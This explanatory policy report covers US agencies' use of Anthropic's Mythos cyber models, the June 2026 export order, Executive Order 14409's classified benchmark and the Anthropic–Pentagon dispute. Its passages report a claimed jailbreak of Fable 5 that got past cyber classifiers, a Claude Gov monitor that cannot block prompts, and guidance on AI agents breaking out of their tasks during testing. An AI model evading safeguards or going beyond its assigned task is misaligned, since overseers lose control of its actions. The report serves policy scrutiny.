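In CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*, Bronwen Aker of Black Hills Information Security asked whether government staff or outside contractors had written the code CISA was scanning, and argued that the public has a right to know. An agency can repair its own program as soon as a developer is free, but if the flaw is in a supplier's product, the agency has to wait for the supplier, and every other customer is exposed until the fix arrives. Officials could say whether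 staff or contractors wrote the code without naming any particular system.

### Other agencies start to experiment

Anthropic was also becoming an ordinary federal supplier again. Its federal contractor status became active again on 12 June, according to *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (Poulson, 2026). In July the Federal Communications Commission restarted a trial of Claude that it had cancelled in March. The trial used Claude for Government, Anthropic's product for sensitive but unclassified work, and had no stated connection with Mythos.

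The Department of Agriculture may have gone further. Tony Brannum, its chief information security officer, said at an event on 25 August that his staff were "starting to pilot some of the Mythos now", according to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*. MeriTalk summarised this as a pilot of "similar capabilities". Brannum could have meant Mythos itself, a product that uses it, or another company's model. He didn't mention any modification or results. An adviser at the Department of Transportation also spoke of Mythos at the event, but his examples were AI agents that track foreign lorries and check reports of stolen cars.

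### Anthropic's agreement with the General Services Administration

On 27 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a government-wide agreement with Anthropic that gives federal, state, local and tribal governments a 40% discount on their use of Claude, with no minimum purchase. It replaces an arrangement that GSA (2025) announced in August 2025, under which agencies paid a nominal $1. Anthropic had extended the earlier offer by a month, to 31 October, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

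The discount applies to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API. According to Anthropic figures reported in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, about 500 government organisations use Claude and the agreement could save the government $1 billion. Anthropic also claims that a state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. Business Today (2026) noted that nobody has independently verified this claim, and that the agreement does not settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

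Claude for Government is separate from Claude Gov, the line of models for classified work. It runs in an environment with FedRAMP High authorisation and became generally available on 30 September. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026), it offers the same capabilities as ordinary Claude in a more secure environment. Anthropic updates the product with its latest commercial models, so agencies get the same models as commercial customers, hosted differently.

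Published accounts of Anthropic's OneGov agreement with GSA do not mention Mythos. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), the 40% discount covers all Claude models "offered to government customers", which would include Mythos only if Anthropic offers it to them. OpenAI's agreement with GSA, by contrast, explicitly includes discounted access to Daybreak. An agency that wants Mythos would presumably still have to go through Anthropic's vetting, and should ask whether the discount applies before it budgets for a large scan.

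The pricing change affects cyber defence even with the ordinary models, because agencies now pay for each scan, as they do with OpenAI. Analysts cited in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* warned that costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. A team that rescans its programs before every release could easily be one of those heavy users. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to 10 months as introductory prices end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

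### No sign of a modified version

No public evidence shows that any civilian agency received the modified Mythos that Barbaccia mentioned. CISA, the best-documented case, seems not to have received it, since Defense One's sources described its access as "full" and did not mention any changes to the model. "Full" is imprecise, and CISA's version may have had restrictions that the sources left out or didn't know about, but nothing suggests that these included OMB's safeguards.

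Barbaccia left the government on 31 August. MeriTalk's *Federal CIO Reflects on Tenure, Calls for Congressional Tech Reforms* describes a talk he gave in July, in which he blamed 50-year-old laws on privacy and paperwork for holding up AI in government. The article does not mention Mythos. By October, Anthropic's verification programme had given government security teams a published way to apply for looser safeguards, which removed some of the need for a modified version.

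The promised guidance has not appeared in public either. In August Cheri Benedict, an adviser in the office of the federal chief information officer, urged agencies to protect their most important systems first. Asked how the government was dealing with the threat that AI agents pose to its suppliers, she said it was "still figuring that out", according to FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that one of four bills introduced in November would have CISA help agencies see and control the AI agents on their networks. That bill would address the security of the agents themselves, but would not give agencies rules for using a restricted model to search their own code.

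In an alert on 30 November, CISA warned about attackers who use AI tools to automate parts of an attack. The agency has responded to numerous such incidents, some of them at federal civilian agencies. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA advises taking systems off the internet where possible, patching the riskiest flaws first, watching for unusual activity and rehearsing the response to a break-in, all of which an agency can do without Mythos.

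## The NSA's use of Mythos and its loss of access

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, but CISA had to wait until June. The NSA spies on foreign networks and also protects the US government's classified and military systems, and a model that finds software flaws can help with both. The agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations.

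Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA had Mythos. One of them said the model's use was spreading within the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and was then arguing in court that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first used the model on its own systems, as most other organisations with access did.

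### From US networks to foreign ones

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays the newspaper's report that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to advise on the model and customise it for particular tasks. A person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The Financial Times could not tell whether the engineers were helping with live hacking or whether the NSA had used Mythos in a real operation. The public accounts don't specify what the engineers changed or which safeguards the agency's version has.

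The New York Times reported more details in August, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described tests of whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament".

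Looking for a way into a foreign network is preparation for spying or sabotage, so it can fairly be called "offensive". But none of these officials said that the NSA had used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

The defensive and offensive work can be identical until the last step. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign ministry uses a certain router. NSA staff can buy the same router, copy its software, and have Mythos look for flaws and write an exploit. A team protecting a US military base that uses the router would do the same. The agency doesn't have to choose between telling the manufacturer about the flaw and using the exploit against the ministry until this work is done.

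The NSA can't get the full benefit of both exploiting a flaw and having it fixed. The base stays exposed as long as the NSA keeps the flaw secret, but once the manufacturer issues a fix, the ministry can install it too. Several US agencies weigh disclosure against secrecy through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A model that finds hundreds of flaws would give them far more of these decisions to make. Project Glasswing members are supposed to share what they learn as far as they can, but neither Anthropic nor the NSA has explained publicly what this means for a spy agency.

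Safeguards don't separate the two uses well either, because a classifier receives the same request in both cases. Anthropic's October rules for government red teams do require approval from someone with authority over the target. A base commander can give that approval, but the NSA won't get it from a foreign ministry, so its work on foreign networks must rest on other terms, which are not public.

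Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law, according to Defense One. Such checks matter for surveillance, but they don't determine which flaws the agency reports and which it keeps secret. "Cyber defence" describes only some of what the NSA does with Mythos, so the term is misleading when applied to the agency's access as a whole.

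### "Not in weeks, but in hours"

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said Rudd had told him this. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

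The Economist printed the line three days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, it spread on social media about a week after that as news that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA". Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, then posted a clarification. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the NSA had used Mythos in a red-team exercise to test the security of internal networks. The official did not dispute that Rudd had talked about hours rather than weeks.

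The correction refutes the claim that Mythos escaped or that an outsider used it to break in, but it weakens Warner's argument less. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that he raised the exercise to argue for faster testing of frontier models before their release, and a successful authorised break-in would still support that argument.

On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* points out that this does not necessarily mean Mythos exploited them. A red team that finds a flaw in a program may still be unable to break into the system that runs it, because the flaw may be out of an attacker's reach or another defence may stop the exploit.

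The model in the exercise was probably Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke, so the NSA would have needed early access to finish a test and brief a senator by then.

Neither Warner nor the officials said whether the testers started inside or outside the classified networks. Isolation is the strongest barrier protecting such networks, and a tester who starts with a working account inside one has already passed it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos similar initial access in its simulated attacks. If the NSA did the same, the exercise shows what a disloyal employee or an intruder already inside could do, but provides little evidence about an attack from the internet.

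The scope is just as unclear. "Almost all" could mean five systems out of six or several hundred out of a thousand, and a "system" could be one database or a whole network. The NSA may also have chosen systems it already suspected were weak. The US government runs so many classified systems that one team is unlikely to have tested most of them in the two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

The testers' skill may also have contributed to the results. Tom's Hardware reports that they paired Mythos with other tools under specific conditions. NSA red teams are among the most skilled in the world, and an expert could do most of the work by telling the model where to look. An attacker without such expertise might achieve much less with the same model.

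If the weeks in Rudd's comparison are how long the NSA's red teams usually take, they could already get into these systems without Mythos, and the model made them faster. That would still be worrying, because a defender who expects an intruder to need weeks has time to notice odd behaviour and respond, but may have no time if the intruder needs an afternoon.

According to the best-supported account, authorised testers using Mythos found flaws in at least some classified systems within hours. This account is consistent with the model's results in independent tests. No official has said publicly how many of the flaws were serious or whether anyone has fixed them.

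### The export order of 12 June

The day after Warner spoke, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. According to a New York Times report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), administration officials called Anthropic at 1:15 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern that they did not define. Anthropic asked for details. At 5:21 pm it learned that the government was putting both models under export controls.

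Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to supply the models to any other country or to anyone who was not a US citizen. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including permanent residents and some of Anthropic's engineers. A Biden administration measure had restricted the export of certain models' weights, but Lutnick's order also stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers.

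Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. It did not explain why it couldn't exclude only foreigners. Presumably it did not know most users' nationalities and couldn't find out in an evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationalities.

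### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reason and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but argued that a general standard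 of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's account of which model was involved is more plausible than the official's, because Glasswing members already had Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers. A way to bypass those classifiers would matter mainly for Fable.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to act. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the president's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that the company was happy to discuss it.

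Several people familiar with the matter said a message from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had influenced the White House most. Several officials called a separate Amazon document misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. The Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had not revealed significant concerns. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order, writing that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

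The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. One unnamed person told Semafor this, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). That would be a much better reason for an emergency order than the jailbreak, since outsiders had already got into Mythos Preview in April. However, the claim rests on that one source, and the government has not published any evidence for it.

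On the public record, the jailbreak doesn't justify the order. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but the experts had less to gain from doing so, and the officials who called Amazon's document misleading worked for the government that issued the order.

### How the NSA lost the model

The order barred only foreigners, and NSA analysts must be US citizens, but they still lost access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic turned it off for everyone. NSA officials took no part in the decision, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the New York Times.

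Some of the agency's analysts heard on Friday 19 June that they would lose access, a source told Defense One. That was a week after the general shutdown. The NSA may have had a separate arrangement that lasted longer, or it may have been slow to tell its staff.

Joshi's official gave a different kind of explanation, saying that the red teams no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If so, the teams that test the country's most sensitive networks relied on membership of a programme that a private company had set up two months earlier and could change as it liked. It would also mean that a Commerce Department order to the company was enough to end their access, although the order was not about the NSA.

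This account doesn't fit some of the other evidence. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. IBTimes UK reports that some American members of Glasswing kept Mythos Preview, and CISA was using that model in the same week. A second source told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official may therefore have meant only that the red teams had lost Mythos 5.

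If the red teams lost only Mythos 5 and kept Mythos Preview, the loss was probably small. The NSA had had Mythos 5 for ten days at most, unless Anthropic supplied it before the release, and it was better than Preview mainly at turning flaws into exploits. If the red teams lost Preview as well, the damage was greater. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems.

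The order worked against its stated purpose. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had secured its systems, but the lockdown took the newest model away from some of the people doing that work.

Anthropic started restoring access on 26 June. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the government had allowed the company to bring Mythos back for select organisations. The government then also lifted the ban on foreigners, about two weeks after imposing it and without a public explanation. By late August, Defense One was describing the NSA's loss of access as temporary, but no public account gives the date the analysts got Mythos 5 back.

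Meanwhile, Anthropic and the White House had begun drafting a shared standard for judging jailbreaks, according to a Politico report relayed by IBTimes UK. It would score how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed and whether it had any real effect. It could have helped in June, when each side relied on its own reading of one demonstration.

### Would weights in an enclave have helped?

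If the NSA had held the weights of Mythos 5 in its own enclave, Anthropic could not have turned the model off. US citizens using a copy already inside the United States would also seem to fall outside an order about foreigners. However, Axios reported that the licence requirement extended to domestic transfers, so Anthropic might have needed permission to deliver a new version.

But the NSA would have had only three days to install the weights, between the release of Mythos 5 and the order. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Even at that speed, the NSA would have been a day late. Agencies usually take much longer to install and approve a model on a classified network. An enclave would more likely have held Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

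Having a model's weights also doesn't give an agency permission to use them. If the red teams' authority came from Glasswing, they might have had to stop when it ended, even with a working copy. A direct contract would be a better basis for that permission. According to the New York Times, White House and intelligence officials were already pushing forward a classified one in June that would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology for intelligence analysis and for finding new vulnerabilities. The contract would need to specify what happens if another part of the government restricts the model. In his June memorandum, the president told agencies to make sure that a company can't disable a military system without approval, but in this case the company was obeying the government.

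The Commerce Department could have avoided much of the trouble by consulting the NSA first, exempting US agencies in its letter, and giving Anthropic a few days to separate those agencies' accounts from other customers'.

A second supplier would also have helped. The order did not apply to GPT-5.5, which had matched an early version of Mythos in one test. Switching has drawbacks, and the government could restrict several companies' models at once if it objected to what they can do. Even so, an agency with two models already set up could have moved its most urgent work to the other model the same day. An enclave is worth paying for mainly where the NSA needs one anyway, for work on classified code and networks.

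## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 2 gives agencies tasks in defending computer networks. Section 3 provides for classified tests of AI models' cyber capability and a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to models before their release.

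Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but did not, saying he did not want to impede the US lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order cut this to 30. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026) called this the only major difference between the two.

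### How a model becomes "covered"

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capability passes a threshold set through classified tests. The order does not state the threshold or describe the tests. It makes three officials responsible for developing them: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser and the commerce secretary (acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST).

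The NSA director then makes the "determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department is not on this second list. Read strictly, the sentence covers only where the threshold lies, and the order never specifies who decides whether a particular model has passed it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the sentence as letting the director decide on each model too, which is the most natural reading because the order assigns that decision to nobody else.

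If the NSA used a test like "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, and required three complete attacks in ten attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview would have just passed. But a model with a long-run success rate of 30% would fail about 38% of such tests by chance. The NSA would also have to choose whether to test with safeguards on or off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should get the same result without safeguards, but Fable would do far worse with them. Choices like these could decide whether a model gets the label, and the government has not published any of them.

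The developer may not learn the result either. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

### Up to 30 days before other partners

A developer who wants to take part first asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to 50 infrastructure operators on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January.

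The order doesn't specify whether officials would use the company's own service or receive the weights, and it doesn't limit them to testing. An agency could spend the 30 days searching its own software for flaws and begin repairs before the model reached 50 more organisations. This head start is probably the main benefit for government defenders, but a month is short for confirming and fixing the flaws a strong model finds. The 90 days in the May draft would have helped them more, but would have kept the model from hospitals and power companies for two months longer.

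The developer and the government choose the other trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for settling disagreements. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. But Anthropic had previously decided alone which infrastructure companies got Mythos, and officials may know better which of them most need protection. Published criteria would make favouritism by either the developer or the government easier to spot.

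Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore refuse to take part and still release its model. According to Just Security, the president would have needed a statute to impose a licensing scheme lawfully, and the order cites none.

Open-weight models fit this process badly, because a developer that has published the weights can't restrict them to trusted partners. The order neither includes nor exempts these models by name, so any exemption would be in the framework that officials wrote later and kept private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown in October. If the framework leaves out open-weight models, it would give the government no early warning of the models that attackers can most easily adapt.

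### What agencies must do, and what limits they face

Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences. For the Pentagon and for national security systems, such as classified networks, it calls only for "appropriate and expeditious action", a standard so vague that almost any response would meet it.

The order required CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, and to expand services that use AI for defence. CISA also had to help organisations such as state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Biometric Update pointed out that the order leaves open whether such organisations have the staff to run these tools securely.

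On 10 June, about three weeks before the deadline, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Under the directive, civilian agencies no longer rely mainly on a fixed severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. Agencies must follow it whether or not they have a restricted model.

The order sets no guardrails for the model versions that agencies use. It doesn't specify whether classifiers must stay on, who must approve a target, how long an agency must keep logs, or whether a person must review a fix. Its closest provision mentions "use" requirements for a model that the government receives before release, but doesn't define them. A civilian agency's limits therefore come from the maker's terms, the agency's own authorisation to operate and existing law. National security agencies also have the June security memorandum, signed three days after the order.

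### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws

Section 2 also required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and private companies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. That was 12 days after the deadline, but Gold Eagle was already receiving reports, so the Treasury may have set it up on time.

According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participants send Gold Eagle flaws that AI models have found. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and passes them on through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA uses to disclose flaws to software makers. If three companies with frontier models find the same flaw in an open-source library, its volunteer maintainers should get one confirmed report. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate scanning. If the three companies announce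 in advance that they plan to scan the same code, two of them can use their computing power on other code.

Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it can't make a supplier write a fix. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to fix first.

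That help will matter more as the number of reports grows. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them. He argued that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and said he needed proof of a flaw's impact before telling anyone to act. However, a flaw that is safe to ignore today may become dangerous when a new model is released. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only make a program unavailable, into a way to run an attacker's code.

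The clearinghouse will interest attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle at the Treasury, and intruders got into some of the department's systems in November. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that the affected systems belonged to the bureau that tracks financial crime, and does not mention Gold Eagle.

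### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework and the benchmark. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, but the official would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, although the order calls for a framework designed "with AI developers". Semafor expected the framework to resemble the model evaluations already under way.

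The White House has no plans to publish the AI framework. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By late August the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme, Government Executive reported, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

| Task | Deadline | What is public |
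|---|---|---|
| Defence of national security and Pentagon systems | 2 July | The order sets no measurable target |
| CISA directives | 2 July | Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | Gold Eagle, announced on 14 July and already running |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the White House, but still unpublished in mid-October |
| Classified benchmark | 1 August | Tests and threshold are secret |

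Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a separate, voluntary agreement about how they police themselves and doesn't replace the order's tests. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year.

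### A label without an appeal

Developers can't refuse the label, though they can decline to give the government access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." The order supports this, since it contains no appeal and its closing section rules out using it as the basis for a claim against the government in court.

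The NSA can't test an unreleased model unless someone supplies it. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. The label has little direct effect, since the order attaches no duty or ban to it. The risk to a developer comes from how others respond, because customers may take the label as a warning and an official considering export controls could hardly ignore it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the result a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

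Officials could fix part of this without a new law. They are already allowed to share assessments with developers, so they could show each company its result and allow a retest. According to the LessWrong comment, most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, which would limit who could check the NSA's work. But a few cleared engineers would be enough to notice, for example, that testers had set up the model badly.

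Critics also doubt that the rest of the process is voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of federally vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the restricted release and the shutdown of Fable as proof that the order had in practice created an approval regime. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

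Neither June case went through the order's process, because officials had not finished the framework. The Fable shutdown used export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the shutdown because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, which is an argument for having a benchmark. The two cases show that the administration can hold back a model without using the order. Developers know this when they consider declining a request for early access, so they are under some pressure to agree even though the law lets them refuse.

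### How much secrecy the tests need

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a well-protected network might use unpatched flaws or the NSA's own techniques, and publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. Public tests also become less reliable when their answers get into training data, as OpenAI thought might have happened with ExploitBench. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it.

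These arguments justify hiding only the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government would not reveal the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even the companies it had invited. Uninvited companies suffer most because, as Semafor noted, they might have to decide whether to join without having seen the rules. Critics cited by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, warned that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Conner points out that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing a model with allied governments, so those governments can't plan either.

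The order doesn't require a report to Congress or give an outside auditor any role, so an NSA director who set the threshold too high or too low might never have to explain why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence they can verify for AI's most consequential outputs, rather than having to trust institutions. The same standard could reasonably apply to the government's tests.

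Agencies can inform defenders without explaining how to carry out an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, publishes how many steps a model completed and in how many attempts. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office published a statement on discoveries by AI companies that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they did not name the affected systems but concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA could likewise publish a short notice for each covered model, stating what kind of capability it found and whether the safeguards were on.

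### From the Commerce Department to the NSA

Before the order, the government's main tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The president signed the order four weeks later, and it doesn't mention CAISI. NIST may advise on the design of the tests but has no stated part in the NSA director's decision.

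Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's report relies on unnamed sources, but the centre did stop publishing its findings, and Congress began asking why in August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

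CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October it published guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling AI agents that break out of their tasks during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from the government. The centre can still publish advice, but the public no longer sees what it learns about particular models.

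Involving the NSA makes sense because its staff know how real intruders work, hold clearances, and can test a model against copies of classified systems. CAISI would struggle to match that on its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

But the NSA is also a customer. It has tested whether Mythos can get into foreign networks, so it stands to gain from the capability that the benchmark measures and from seeing each new model up to 30 days before other partners. It might therefore be slow to publicise a dangerous ability that it finds useful. CAISI has no such stake, so it is the better choice for reporting results to the public, even if the NSA runs the hardest tests.

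CAISI's new closeness to the White House could work against this. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expected the arrangement to make it more prominent and perhaps better funded. More funding would let CAISI test more models, but outsiders could judge its independence only if it were free to publish the results.

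## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the rules of NSPM-11

Executive Order 14409 doesn't settle whether a model's maker or the state may limit how an agency uses the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about this since autumn 2025. Three days after signing the order, President Trump answered the question for national security agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11).

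### The two limits Anthropic kept

The fullest account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026. It sets out the facts that neither side contested and includes some details missing from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

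Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Any refusals therefore come from the model's training.

While negotiating a new deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

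Neither limit affects cyber defence, but an analyst who scans code for flaws would still lose access to Claude when the Pentagon removed it.

### The ban and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge later noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

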